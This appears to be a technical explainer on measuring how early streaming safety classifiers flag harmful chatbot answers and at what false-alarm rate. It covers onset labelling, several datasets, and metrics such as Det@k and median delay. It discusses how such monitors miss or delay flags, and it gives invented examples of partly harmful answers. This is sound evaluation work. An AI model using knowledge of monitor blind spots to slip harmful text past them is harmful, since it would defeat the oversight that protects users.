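# Measuring how early a streaming safety classifier detects harm, and at what false-alarm rate

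## How a safety classifier judges an unfinished answer

A safety classifier is a model that reads text from a conversation with an AI system and estimates how likely that text is to be harmful. Companies that run chatbots commonly use one to check the language model's answers, because safety training does not make the language model refuse everything it should. A streaming safety classifier scores an answer repeatedly while the language model is still writing it, so the application can cut the answer off partway through. The classifier can misjudge whether an answer is harmful, and even when it judges correctly, it can stop the answer too late or before anything harmful has appeared.

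A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from the user's request and the tokens it has already produced. Chat products usually show tokens as they arrive, so the user starts reading the answer before it is finished. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes two options for an application whose classifier needs the finished answer. The application can hold the answer back until the classifier has checked it, which makes the user wait, or it can show the tokens immediately, in which case the user may read the harmful part before the classifier finishes checking it.

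Scoring each prefix (the part of the answer generated so far) mostly avoids that choice, but it gives the classifier less information because the rest of the answer hasn't been written yet. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could continue as a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure.

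Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, found that classifiers trained on complete answers wrongly flagged far more benign answers when run on prefixes. They fine-tuned several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. On complete answers, the 7-billion-parameter version caught 92.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the benign ones. On growing prefixes, it caught 98.4% and wrongly flagged 36.8%. The false-alarm rate also rose in the smaller versions, from 1.9% to 20.8% at 1.5 billion parameters and from 3.2% to 12.4% at 0.5 billion.

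Li and colleagues blame the mismatch between training on whole texts and running on fragments. The number of checks can't be the only cause, though every extra prefix is another chance for a false alarm. Their own classifier, the Streaming Content Monitor, also runs at every token, yet at 7 billion parameters it wrongly flagged only 2.3% of benign answers while catching 97.2% of harmful ones. They trained it with labels on individual tokens as well as on whole answers.

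Llama Guard, from 2023, is the usual example of a classifier for finished answers. That same year, the toolkits LLM Guard and Guardrails were already running such classifiers on partial output. Many classifiers designed for streaming appeared in 2025, including the Streaming Content Monitor, *Kelp* (2025) and the streaming version of the classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which also describes a version for finished answers. Many more followed in 2026, and some papers, such as *ADTGuard* (2026), now report separate scores for each classifier on finished answers and on streams.

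### One stream, step by step

Suppose a user asks for help with poaching, and the language model starts with a warning but then helps anyway. Li and colleagues quote an answer like this. The classifier runs after each sentence. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Step | What the new sentence does | Score of the prefix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls poaching illegal | 0.04 | continue |
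| 2 | Describes the damage to local communities | 0.03 | continue |
| 3 | Turns to readers who are determined to do it | 0.38 | continue |
| 4 | Gives the first instruction | 0.46 | continue |
| 5 | Gives the second instruction | 0.88 | flag, stop |
| 6 | Gives the third instruction | 0.93 | (never shown) |

At each step the prefix grows by one sentence. The classifier takes in the request and the prefix together and returns a score between 0 and 1. The request has to be there as context, because "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless or not depending on what the user wanted cooked. The application then compares the score with the threshold. Below it, the answer continues. At or above it, the application raises a flag and stops the answer. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, write the decision at step $i$ as

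$$d_i = \mathbf{1}\left[\,p_\theta(\text{unsafe} \mid x, y_{\le \tau_i}) \ge \eta\,\right]$$

where $x$ is the request, $y_{\le \tau_i}$ is the prefix at the $i$-th check and $\eta$ is the threshold. The result is 1 for a flag and 0 for letting the text through.

A decision rule turns the step scores into a flag. The simplest rule is a single threshold, but one stray high score is enough to trigger it. Qwen3Guard's streaming version therefore requires two unsafe tokens in a row. Lenin and colleagues combine both ideas in a classifier that flags on one score of at least 0.975 or two consecutive scores of at least 0.70. The rule affects when the flag comes, even when the scores stay the same. In the poaching example, requiring two consecutive scores above 0.5 would delay the flag to step 6, and the user would get one more instruction.

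Once a classifier flags an answer as unsafe, later scores can't reverse the verdict. Lenin and colleagues call such a verdict "latched", and *NExT-Guard* (2026) applies the same rule when it scores streaming classifiers, counting an answer as unsafe if the classifier triggers at any time. This matches what happens in use, because the application can't take back text the user has already read, as Yu and colleagues point out, and an answer that it has stopped gets no chance to turn out harmless. The timing of a run is therefore described by its first flag, the first step at which the classifier calls the answer unsafe. Evaluators set the first flag to infinity if that never happens. In the table, it is step 5.

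(Stopping is only one thing an application can do with a flag. *PGuard* (2026) also allows for reporting it, steering the answer elsewhere, or passing the flagged text to a slower second classifier. For measuring time these all count as the same event.)

The other number is the onset, the first step at which the answer counts as harmful under the labelling rule in use. In the example, the onset is step 4, so the flag came one step late. Lenin and colleagues place the onset at the first character of the earliest passage that makes the answer unsafe. If the language model repeats the question and adds a warning before giving instructions, the onset is where the instructions start. Changing the labelling rule can move the onset without changing when the classifier first flags the answer.

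### How often to check

The same procedure works if the classifier runs at points other than the ends of sentences. Yu and colleagues treat token-level, sentence-level and whole-answer checking as one procedure with three different schedules, where a schedule lists the points at which the classifier runs. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the token-level schedule is $(1, 2, \dots, T)$, the sentence-level schedule lists the positions where sentences end, and the whole-answer schedule is $(T)$. The average answer in their timing tests had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, so the classifier would run 160 times at the token level, 16 times at the sentence level and once for the whole answer.

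Some schedules fall in between. The Qwen team simulated a stream for their finished-answer classifier by rerunning it after every 32 tokens, so a 160-token answer would be checked five times. *PGuard* has an option to score only every $p$ tokens.

A "sentence" can also be just a clause. Yu and colleagues cut the text at commas as well as full stops, so many of their chunks are clauses, and the average chunk is ten tokens long. A classifier that flags harm "within two steps" has seen two tokens if it checks after every token, but about twenty if it checks after every chunk, so the step count means little unless the evaluator states the unit.

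People choose a checking schedule partly based on the delay it adds. Each check in Yu and colleagues' system takes 36 milliseconds, so the sixteen checks in an average answer would add 576 milliseconds if run in sequence. The system instead checks each chunk while the language model writes the next, which reduces the added delay to 36 milliseconds at generation speeds up to 160 tokens per second. Users see a chunk only after it passes, so a flag on the onset chunk comes before anyone has read it. If an application shows text immediately, the flag comes just after the chunk appears.

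Token-level classifiers need a check that takes much less computation. The classifier in *HaloGuard 2.0* carries its internal state forward from token to token instead of rereading the prefix, and takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when one Nvidia H100 chip handles 64 answers at a time. *PGuard* reuses the internal activations of the language model that is writing the answer, which adds between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total running time on a model with 122 billion parameters.

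Yu and colleagues also argue that token-level decisions are unstable because single tokens carry too little meaning. This seems only half right. A token-level classifier such as Qwen3Guard's scores the whole prefix, so its verdict at token 40 is based on all 40 tokens. However, it does make many more checks, most of them in the middle of a phrase.

### What can happen to an answer

For a harmful answer, the outcome depends on where the first flag falls relative to the onset. The evaluator chooses how many steps after the onset a flag can come and still count as prompt. The table uses a limit of one step and the poaching answer, whose onset is at step 4.

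| Answer | First flag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | step 1, 2 or 3 | premature |
| Harmful | step 4 or 5 | prompt |
| Harmful | step 6 | late |
| Harmful | never | missed |
| Safe | never | passed |
| Safe | any step | false alarm |

People disagree about whether the premature row counts as a success. The user never saw anything harmful, but the classifier flagged text that was still harmless and could also have begun a safe answer.

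Kavumba and colleagues would count many of these flags as successes, because their classifier, StreamGuard, forecasts how harmful the likely continuations of a prefix are. It should give "To build a bomb, first you must" a high score even though the answer has disclosed nothing yet. A classifier that looks for harm already in the text should let the same words through. In their test on 813 harmful answers, they therefore count a flag as on time if it comes by the end of the first sentence that human annotators marked as unsafe. StreamGuard at 8 billion parameters flagged 92.6% of the answers on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard's streaming classifier of the same size, in its strict mode, flagged 89.9% on time and 2.2% late, and missed 7.9%.

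The on-time figure counts premature and prompt flags together, so it doesn't show how many flags came before there was any evidence. In 91% of those answers the marked sentence was the first one, so the test also provides little information about harm that starts halfway through.

### The basic measures

Leave the timing out and only four counts remain. Lenin and colleagues tested their classifier on XSTest-Response, a set of 446 answers to requests that sound risky but are mostly benign. Their published error rates correspond to these counts:

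| | Flagged at some step | Never flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 73 | 5 | 78 |
| Safe answers | 20 | 348 | 368 |

The standard measures are ratios of these numbers.

- The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags: 73/78, or 93.6%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe answers that it flags: 20/368, or 5.4%. When a flag at any step counts, as here, this is the streaming false-positive rate (SFPR).
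- Precision is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful: 73/93, or 78.5%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, here 85.4%. It is high only if both are high.

Unlike the detection and false-alarm rates, precision depends on how common harmful answers are. In this set, about one answer in six is harmful. If the same classifier judged 10,000 answers of which 100 were harmful, at the same two rates, it would flag about 94 harmful answers and 538 safe ones. Precision would drop to about 15%, and F1 would drop with it.

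None of these measures accounts for timing either. The 73 catches would count the same if every flag had come on the last token, after the user had read everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports that streaming lowers F1 by around two points on average compared with the finished-answer version, but F1 doesn't measure how much harmful text reached the user before the flag.

Timing alone is also an inadequate measure, because a classifier that flags every answer at step 1 catches all the harm immediately but makes the chatbot unusable. A less extreme case appears in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), where a classifier with a threshold set low to intercept harm early interrupted 28.5% of benign answers.

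More often, the classifier that catches harm sooner also stops more safe answers. Yu and colleagues ran both versions of Qwen3Guard, at 8 billion parameters, on the benchmark WildGuardTest. The finished-answer version, rerun after every sentence, flagged 71.5% of harmful answers within the first two sentences, while the streaming version flagged 52.8%. But the finished-answer version also stopped 7.9% of safe answers, compared with 4.0% for the streaming version. Reporting only one of these measures would mislead, so an evaluation has to include both how soon a classifier catches harmful answers and how many safe answers it stops, using the same threshold and decision rule for both.

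## Marking where the harm begins

To measure how early a classifier detects harm in an answer, an evaluator needs to know where the harm begins. Many safety datasets don't record this, because they give each answer a single label, harmful or safe. With only that label, an evaluator can't tell whether a flag on the third sentence is premature, prompt or late. PolyGuardMix, a collection of conversations in 17 languages, labels answers this way. When Lenin and colleagues trained a multilingual version of their classifier on it, they treated all 251,791 harmful answers as harmful from the first token, which is probably wrong for some of them.

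Someone therefore has to mark where the harm begins in each answer. Researchers have done this by having people read the answers, asking a language model, sampling possible continuations, and writing answers whose onset of harm they know in advance.

### Reading the answers

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how human annotators marked where harm begins in Qwen3GuardTest, the test set the Qwen team released with its classifier. The team sampled answers from public safety datasets and its own collection, split each one into sentences, and asked the annotators for the earliest sentence in which the content becomes unsafe or controversial. It asked for a sentence because annotators seldom agree on the exact token. After the team discarded answers with conflicting annotations, 813 harmful answers remained, which form the response_loc split. Another 569 include the reasoning that the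 language model wrote before its answer.

A sentence label shows which sentence the harm begins in, but not which token. If the marked sentence has 25 tokens and a token-level classifier flags the tenth, the flag could be early, on time or late. Kavumba and colleagues point out that the marked sentence typically opens with neutral words, so the start of the sentence is a poor onset. Their timing test therefore accepts any flag up to the sentence's last word, which favors the classifier because late flags can count as on time.

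The discarded answers, on which annotators disagreed, are probably the ones where the start of the harm is hardest to mark, so results on the remaining 813 describe the clearer cases.

### Asking a language model

Having people read hundreds of thousands of answers is too expensive, so for their first training corpus Lenin and colleagues asked a model judge to quote, word for word, the first passage that makes an answer unsafe. A program then searched the answer for the quote and recorded its position, so the judge didn't have to count characters. If the exact search failed, the program tried normalised text or only the beginning of the quote. A weakness of this method is that the judge may quote the most shocking passage even when a milder unsafe one came first. Where two judges disagreed, the researchers marked the answer as contested and left it out of training.

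Li and colleagues wanted a label on every token in FineHarm, the dataset behind their Streaming Content Monitor. They first tried comparing how likely each word was under a censored and an uncensored version of the same model, and then tried asking a strong language model to point out the harmful words. They checked the results by hand and found neither method good enough. Instead, they had a language model label each sentence, and marked every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful.

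Although FineHarm labels individual tokens, its first harmful token is the first content word of the first harmful sentence, so the onset is no finer than the one the Qwen team got from human readers. If a harmful sentence begins "Most people keep a ladder in the garage", then "people", "keep" and "ladder" all count as harmful. The labels also switch back to benign when a harmless sentence follows a harmful one. An evaluator who wants an onset should take the first harmful sentence and ignore any later switches, because the user has already read the harmful part.

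FineHarm contains 12,837 harmful and 16,245 benign answers, drawn from the safety dataset WildGuard and from an uncensored language model that Li and colleagues prompted themselves. They started with 14,064 harmful and 29,564 benign answers and kept only those whose sentence labels agreed with the label on the whole answer. If that filter accounts for the whole reduction, the language model that labeled the sentences marked at least one as harmful in 45% of the answers originally labeled benign. Either it labeled too many sentences harmful or many of the original labels were wrong, and both possibilities are reasons to check the sentence labels before trusting them.

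Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a dataset with labels for prefixes. For some of its conversations, language models wrote safe and unsafe answers to simulated harmful requests. The rest come from Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset. Of StreamSafe's roughly 61,500 examples, 52,600 are partial conversations cut from the roughly 7,700 full ones in its training and validation splits. The test split has 1,200 full conversations, of which 683 are safe and 517 are unsafe or uncertain.

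Yu and colleagues derive all the prefix labels for a harmful answer from one marked sentence, the earliest with unsafe evidence. If the marked sentence is the fourth chunk of a ten-chunk answer, they keep the three-chunk prefix and one shorter prefix as safe examples, and the prefixes ending at chunks 4, 5 and 6, plus the whole answer, as unsafe examples. Marking the wrong sentence can therefore mislabel several examples, and the researchers inspected only a subset by hand.

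The program that cuts text into chunks adds a smaller error. It splits at punctuation even inside decimal numbers, abbreviations, web addresses and code, so it cuts "2.5 litres" at the decimal point. It also ignores any text after the last punctuation mark. In answers full of numbers, a delay of "two steps" may be only a few words.

### Sampling what comes next

The Qwen team labelled its training data with a different idea: if nearly everything that could follow a prefix makes a harmful answer, the harm has probably begun. For each token $i$ of a harmful answer, several language models continue the prefix $m$ times in total. The finished-answer version of Qwen3Guard then judges each completed text $C_{i,j}$. The prefix passes if

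$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\,C_{i,j}\text{ is unsafe or controversial}\,\right] \ge 0.85$$

The team chose 85% because it agreed well with human annotators in pilot experiments.

This test alone would put many onsets too early. Some language models will continue almost any opening into something harmful, so even an innocent word like "The" can pass. A second judge, a large Qwen3 model, therefore reads only the prefix and is instructed not to guess what follows. The onset is the first token at which the continuations pass the test and the second judge also labels the prefix unsafe. That token and every later one get the whole answer's label, either unsafe or controversial.

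Sampling noise tends to place the onset too early, unless the second judge blocks it, and using more continuations per prefix reduces this error. Suppose that 80% of all continuations of some prefix are harmful, so the prefix should fail the 85% test. With 16 samples it passes if at least 14 are harmful, which happens by chance about 35% of the time. With 128 samples the chance falls to about 9%. These errors don't cancel out, because the onset is set at the earliest prefix that passes. If three neighbouring prefixes all have a true share of 80%, and each gets 16 fresh samples, the chance that at least one passes is about 73%. Using more samples takes more compute, and even 16 continuations per token means generating and judging 3,200 texts for a 200-token answer.

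Testing another classifier against labels made with Qwen3Guard partly measures how well it agrees with Qwen3Guard. The Qwen team used such labels for training and relied on human readers for the timing test, which seems the right choice.

### Writing answers with a known onset

In their second training corpus, Lenin and colleagues knew where harm began without searching for it, because a language model wrote the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately. The onset is the point where the two join. The opening might restate the question, give a caveat, refuse, or offer a general overview. Of the 53,282 harmful answers in this corpus, 27,280 (51.2%) begin with safe text. Each harmful answer is paired with a safe one that the same generator wrote for the same request, and an independent judge checked both labels.

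The onsets that Lenin and colleagues call exact mark the join exactly, but the explicit harm can start a few tokens later, because a harmful piece may open with neutral words such as "The first thing to do is". This error is small compared with a whole sentence.

A bigger worry is that constructed answers resemble each other. A classifier trained on them may learn to recognise this generator's transitions and do worse on a real answer that drifts into harm gradually. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their timing test, which favours classifiers trained on the second corpus because the held-out answers came from the same process.

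### Explicit harm or likely harm

Even perfect annotators would disagree about some onsets, because people mean two different things by the word "begins".

On the explicit-harm view, the onset is the first step at which the text so far is harmful, regardless of what follows. HaloGuard defines the onset this way, and Qwen3Guard's labels mark the same kind of onset after the second judge has reviewed them.

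On the likely-harm view, the onset is the point at which a harmful answer has become probable. This is the natural reading of StreamGuard, the forecasting classifier from Kavumba and colleagues. They define the risk of a prefix as the average harmfulness of its possible continuations:

$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y} \sim q}\left[\,O(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, \tilde{y})\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{\le t}$ is the prefix, and $\tilde{y}$ is a continuation drawn from $q$, a language model or mixture of models. The symbol $\Vert$ denotes concatenation, and $O$ is a judge's score between 0 and 1 for the completed answer. StreamGuard learns $V$ directly and needs no onset. To get an onset from $V$, an evaluator has to choose a cut-off $c$ and take the first step where $V \ge c$.

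Suppose a user asks how to get into a cinema without paying. The answer and the risk values below are invented, and the cut-off is 0.85.

| Step | New sentence | Risk $V$ | Harmful as it stands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cinemas lose money when people skip the ticket desk." | 0.20 | no |
| 2 | "Still, staff can't watch every door." | 0.60 | no |
| 3 | "If you want to get in unnoticed, this is how." | 0.95 | no |
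| 4 | "Wait by the side exit until a film ends." | 1.00 | yes |
| 5 | "Walk in while the crowd is coming out." | 1.00 | yes |

A classifier flags the answer at step 3. The explicit-harm onset is step 4, so the flag is premature by one step. The likely-harm onset is step 3, so the same flag is on time by that measure. A flag at step 4 would have been on time for the explicit-harm onset and one step late for the likely-harm onset.

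The argument for the likely-harm view is that an application should stop the answer before the user reads the instructions. By step 3 there is little doubt that the answer will become harmful, so it seems unreasonable to penalize a classifier for flagging it at that point.

However, $V$ depends on which language model writes the continuations. A cautious model might follow step 3 with "buy a ticket", while an uncensored one would almost never do so, so the same text can have a different onset. With a compliant enough model, $V$ could exceed the cut-off before the answer starts, because the request alone makes harm likely. A classifier that ignored the answer and judged only the request would then have perfect timing.

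Kavumba and colleagues have evidence that the choice of continuation model matters in practice. When Llama 3 8B supplied all the continuations for training, the classifier flagged 93.8% of the response_loc answers on time, compared with 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B supplied them. A difference of about eight points is large for a swap between two ordinary language models, though it shows the effect on a trained classifier and not on the onsets themselves. Their standard setup draws 16 continuations per prefix from four models to reduce the dependence on any one of them.

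Explicit harm is the better default for measuring timing, because two evaluators can look at the same text and argue about whether step 4 is harmful without first agreeing on a continuation model and a cut-off. An evaluator who cares about forecasting can add the likely-harm onset as a second measurement, naming the models that wrote the continuations. When classifiers are compared, their delays should be measured using the same definition.

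### Doubtful cases

Some labelling schemes have a third category between safe and unsafe, which can also shift the onset. StreamSafe labels a prefix "uncertain" when it shows signs of risk but not enough evidence for a confident verdict. Step 3 of the cinema answer would fit this label. An evaluator would place the onset at step 3 if uncertain steps count as harmful, and at step 4 if they count as safe. Evaluators who count them as harmful can therefore adopt the likely-harm view without having decided to. StreamSafe's published counts combine uncertain and unsafe examples, so readers can't tell from them how much of the data is uncertain.

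Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label sounds similar but covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application's policy, which reading the rest of the answer may not settle. The annotators of response_loc marked the earliest sentence that was unsafe or controversial. Qwen3Guard's loose mode treats controversial content as safe, so it has to match onsets it may be designed to ignore. This could explain part of the difference Kavumba and colleagues measured at 8 billion parameters, where the loose mode missed 9.6% of the answers and the strict mode missed 7.9%.

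People also disagree about whether an answer is harmful at all. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors made by an intermediate version of their classifier and attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to differences in policy, with some errors counted under both. Developers have a motive to blame the benchmark, so these shares may be too high. Still, a marked onset can't be more reliable than the judgement that the answer is harmful, and that judgement is unreliable for many answers.

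Lenin and colleagues and the Qwen team both removed the disputed answers, which makes the data cleaner. For a test set, keeping them and recording both annotators' onsets would be more informative. If one annotator chose step 4 and the other step 6, a flag at step 7 is one to three steps late, and the evaluator can report that range.

### Harm from the first token

A dataset with accurate onset labels can still be useless for testing timing if the harm almost always starts at the same point. In HaloGuard's first training corpus, 141,599 of the 144,721 harmful answers (97.8%) are harmful from the first token. Lenin and colleagues consider this a natural result of using language models with weakened safety training, which tend to comply immediately.

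When the harm begins at an answer's first token, a flag can't be premature, and counting steps from the onset gives the same number as counting from the start of the answer. A classifier that judges only the request and flags at token 1 looks ideal on these answers. Using matched pairs of safe and harmful answers, Lenin and colleagues found that the classifier they trained on this corpus had largely learned to do that. Only the remaining 3,122 answers, 2.2% of the total, can show whether a classifier waits for the harm.

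Human-marked data can have the same pattern. In response_loc, only about 73 of the 813 answers have a marked sentence later than the first. In FineHarm, Li and colleagues found harmful words spread roughly evenly over the length of the answers. This doesn't show where the harm begins, because it counts every harmful word, and an answer that is harmful from beginning to end also has an even spread, with its onset at the start.

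### Choosing a test set

The collections differ in size, in how their onsets came about and in how precise those onsets are.

| Collection | Harmful answers | Safe answers | Source of the onset | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| response_loc | 813 | 0 | human annotators | sentence |
| StreamSafe, test split | 517, including uncertain | 683 | one marked sentence per answer, a subset checked by hand | chunk |
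| FineHarm | 12,837 | 16,245 | language model | sentence |
| HaloGuard, first corpus | 144,721 | 333,811 | quote from a model judge | start of the quote |
| HaloGuard, second corpus | 53,282 | 52,761 | join between two pieces | start of the harmful piece |

None of them is good enough on its own. An evaluator can get to a usable test set as follows.

1. Choose the explicit-harm or the likely-harm definition, decide what to do with uncertain and controversial content, and write both decisions down before running any classifier.
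2. Match the precision of the labels to the step. Sentence labels are fine for a classifier that runs after every sentence. They can't support a claim that a token-level classifier reacts within five tokens.
3. Count the harmful answers whose onset comes after the first step, and report results on them separately. If a classifier catches 80% of 73 such answers promptly, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. With 400 answers it is about four.
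4. If there are too few, add constructed answers with safe openings of varying length and kind. Keep the natural answers as a separate group, so that a classifier which only handles the constructed ones stands out.
5. Have two people mark the onsets in a random sample, including any that a model or a program produced. Report how often they agree to within one step, and keep their disagreements as ranges.
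6. Add safe answers on the same subjects, ideally to the same requests, so that the set can also measure false alarms. On its own, response_loc can't.
7. Check where each classifier's training data came from. Remove any overlap with the test set, and be wary of a test whose answers or labels came from the same process as one competitor's training data.

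## Measuring detection within k steps

Once the onset of harm is marked in each harmful answer in a test set, an evaluator can run the classifier on the answers and compare its first flag in each with the marked onset. Researchers summarize this comparison with several measures, which can give very different numbers for the same classifier, mainly because they differ in how they treat premature flags and misses.

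### Running the evaluation

Yu and colleagues replay finished answers from a test set instead of generating new ones. A program reveals each answer to the classifier one step at a time, as in live use, and converts each classifier output into "safe" or "unsafe". On a harmful answer, the program stops at the first "unsafe" result and records that step as the first flag. On a safe answer, it runs the classifier on every prefix.

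It is better to keep running the classifier after the first unsafe verdict on harmful answers too, and to save every score. This takes more computing time, but the evaluator can then find the first flags under a different threshold or decision rule without rerunning it.

The timing depends on how the program converts the classifier's output into a flag. Yu and colleagues' classifier writes "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", and their streaming tests count "uncertain" as unsafe. If they counted only "unsafe", some flags would come later and others would disappear, on both harmful and safe answers. The evaluator therefore has to use the same conversion for the timing results and the false-alarm rate.

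A replay also leaves out the time the classifier takes to decide. A fast language model, writing 160 tokens per second, produces about six tokens during one of Yu and colleagues' 36-millisecond checks. If the application shows text immediately, the evaluator should add these tokens to the delay. The effect is smaller for token-level classifiers. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, in every case less time than Llama 3 8B needs to write one token.

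### Ten harmful answers

The rest of this section uses a hypothetical test of ten harmful answers, each with ten sentences of equal length. The classifier runs after every sentence. The delay is the position of the first flag minus the position of the onset, so a premature flag has a negative delay.

| Answer | Onset | First flag | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 |
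| D | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| F | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| G | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| H | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| I | 6 | never | none |
| J | 8 | 9 | 1 |

This classifier is fairly good. It flags seven answers at the onset or one sentence later. It flags E and G before they contain anything harmful, and it misses I.

### Counting from the start of the answer

Det@k is the share of harmful answers that the classifier flags within the first $k$ steps. Yu and colleagues define it as

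$$\text{Det@}k = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{j \in U}\mathbf{1}[\,f_j \le k\,]$$

where $U$ is the set of harmful answers and $f_j$ is the first flag on answer $j$. A miss counts as a failure for every $k$, because its first flag is infinite. A premature flag counts as a success if it comes by step $k$.

In the example, the classifier flags A, B, C, D, E and G by step 2, so Det@2 is 60%. A classifier that flagged every answer at its onset would score 50%, because only five of the ten answers have become harmful by then. The example classifier scores higher because it flags E and G before they become harmful.

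The table compares the two classifiers at the values of $k$ that Yu and colleagues report.

| $k$ | Det@k, example classifier | Det@k, flagging exactly at each onset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% |
| 6 | 80% | 90% |

The right-hand column is the share of answers whose onset comes by step $k$. Any evaluator with marked onsets can compute it without running a classifier, and should report it next to Det@k. A Det@k above this share proves that some flags were premature, but a lower one doesn't show whether any were. At $k = 6$, the example classifier's Det@k is ten points below the share, and two of its eight catches are premature.

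Det@k's main advantage is that it doesn't need onset labels, so an evaluator can compute it on any dataset that labels whole answers as harmful or safe. It is also a reasonable measure of timing when harm nearly always starts at step 1.

Yu and colleagues also report the mean first detection sentence (MFDS), the average position of the first flag:

$$\text{MFDS} = \frac{1}{|U_{\text{det}}|}\sum_{j \in U_{\text{det}}} f_j$$

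Here $U_{\text{det}}$ contains only the harmful answers that the classifier flagged at some point. A lower MFDS is meant to be better. In the example, the step numbers of the nine first flags add up to 27, so MFDS is 27/9 = 3.0.

Because MFDS leaves out misses, a classifier can improve its score by missing answers where harm comes late. If the example classifier also missed J, its remaining eight flags would add up to 18 and its MFDS would improve to 2.25. Premature flags also improve MFDS, so the classifier that flags exactly at every onset scores 3.3, worse than the example classifier.

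MFDS is also sensitive to a few very late flags, as any mean is. On WildGuardTest, Yu and colleagues measured nearly the same MFDS for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (8.22) and the finished-answer version of Qwen3Guard (8.25), even though Qwen3Guard flagged 71.5% of the harmful answers within two steps and GPT-5.5 only 39.4%. Qwen3Guard flagged 79.6% within six steps, so its later flags must have come at around step 35 or beyond on average to raise its mean to 8.25.

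An evaluator who reports MFDS should at least report the share of misses next to it. I see little reason to prefer MFDS to Det@k at several values of $k$, which shows both early and late detections.

### Counting from the onset

Onset-based detection within $k$ is the share of harmful answers that the classifier first flags at the onset step or in the $k-1$ steps after it:

$$\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{j \in U}\mathbf{1}[\,o_j \le f_j \le o_j + k - 1\,]$$

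where $o_j$ is the onset of answer $j$. With $k = 1$, only a flag at the onset itself counts. With $k = 2$, the classifier has one more step.

Both premature flags and misses count as failures here. To keep them apart, the evaluator should report all four outcomes, which always add up to 100%:

| Outcome | Condition | Example, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Premature | $f_j < o_j$ | 20% (E, G) |
| Prompt | $o_j \le f_j \le o_j + k - 1$ | 70% (A, B, C, D, F, H, J) |
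| Late | $o_j + k - 1 < f_j < \infty$ | 0% |
| Missed | $f_j = \infty$ | 10% (I) |

Readers who count premature flags as successes can add the first two rows to get 90%. Readers can't subtract premature flags from Det@k, because a Det@2 of 60% doesn't show how many there were.

Raising $k$ allows later flags to count as prompt detections, but premature flags and misses still don't count. In the example, onset-based detection is 30% within one step and 70% within two, and it stays at 70% for any larger $k$. The evaluator can therefore see when allowing more steps stops raising the detection rate.

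The result also depends on the mix of onsets in the test set. On the three answers harmful from the first step, the classifier is prompt every time. On the other seven, it is prompt on four (57%) and premature on two (29%), and it misses one (14%).

Yu and colleagues mark an onset when they build the prefixes in StreamSafe, but they measure all their published timing scores from the start of the answer. Measuring detection from the onset would have been more informative for answers where harm develops gradually, which they built the dataset to cover.

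**Median delay.** The share caught within $k$ steps depends on the choice of $k$, so it helps to report the median delay as well. The mean is a poor choice because early and late flags cancel out. In the example, the premature flags contribute −4 steps and the late-by-one flags contribute +4, so the mean delay over the nine detected answers is zero, even though only three flags came at the onset.

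The median delay depends on how the evaluator treats premature flags and misses. Over all nine detected answers, it is 0 steps. If the evaluator leaves out the premature flags and counts the miss as an infinite delay, the eight values are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and ∞, and the median is 1 step. I'd use this second version because it measures how long the classifier usually takes once an answer has become harmful without having been stopped. The median stays finite unless the classifier misses half or more of these answers, and then it is right to report no typical delay.

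The share of premature flags has to appear next to the median delay, because answers flagged prematurely are left out of the median. A classifier could flag the difficult answers prematurely and get a short median delay on the easy ones that remain.

### When only the sentence is marked

A token-level classifier flags a particular token, but human annotators usually mark a whole sentence. Researchers have handled this mismatch in two ways.

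The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses an exact-hit rate, the share of harmful answers in which the first flagged token lies inside the marked sentence. If the sentence runs from token $a_j$ to token $e_j$ and the first flag comes at token $t_j$, a hit means $a_j \le t_j \le e_j$. Premature flags, late flags and misses all count as failures. Kavumba and colleagues use an on-time rate, which requires only $t_j \le e_j$.

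In the ten-answer example, the flags on A, B and D are exact hits, so the exact-hit rate is 30%. The on-time rate also counts the premature flags on E and G, so it is 50%. Of the remaining answers, 40% of the total are flagged late and 10% are missed. Onset-based detection within two steps is 70% for the same flags, because it allows the classifier one more sentence to raise a flag.

Neither rate measures the delay inside the sentence. Long sentences therefore make hits easier.

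### Share of the answer read

Some researchers report the share of a harmful answer that the classifier reads before its first flag. For an answer of $T_j$ tokens first flagged at token $t_j$, the share is $t_j / T_j$, and the evaluator averages it over the answers. Premature flags lower the average, which makes the classifier look better. If the classifier never flags an answer, the evaluator must either leave that answer out or count it as 100%.

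In the example, the nine detected answers average 30% read. Including answer I, which the classifier missed, as fully read raises the average to 37%. I'd count misses this way because the user gets to read the whole answer.

Answer length strongly affects this measure. If each of the ten answers ran ten sentences longer and the first flags stayed where they were, the 30% would fall to 15%, even though the user would have seen the same text before the flag.

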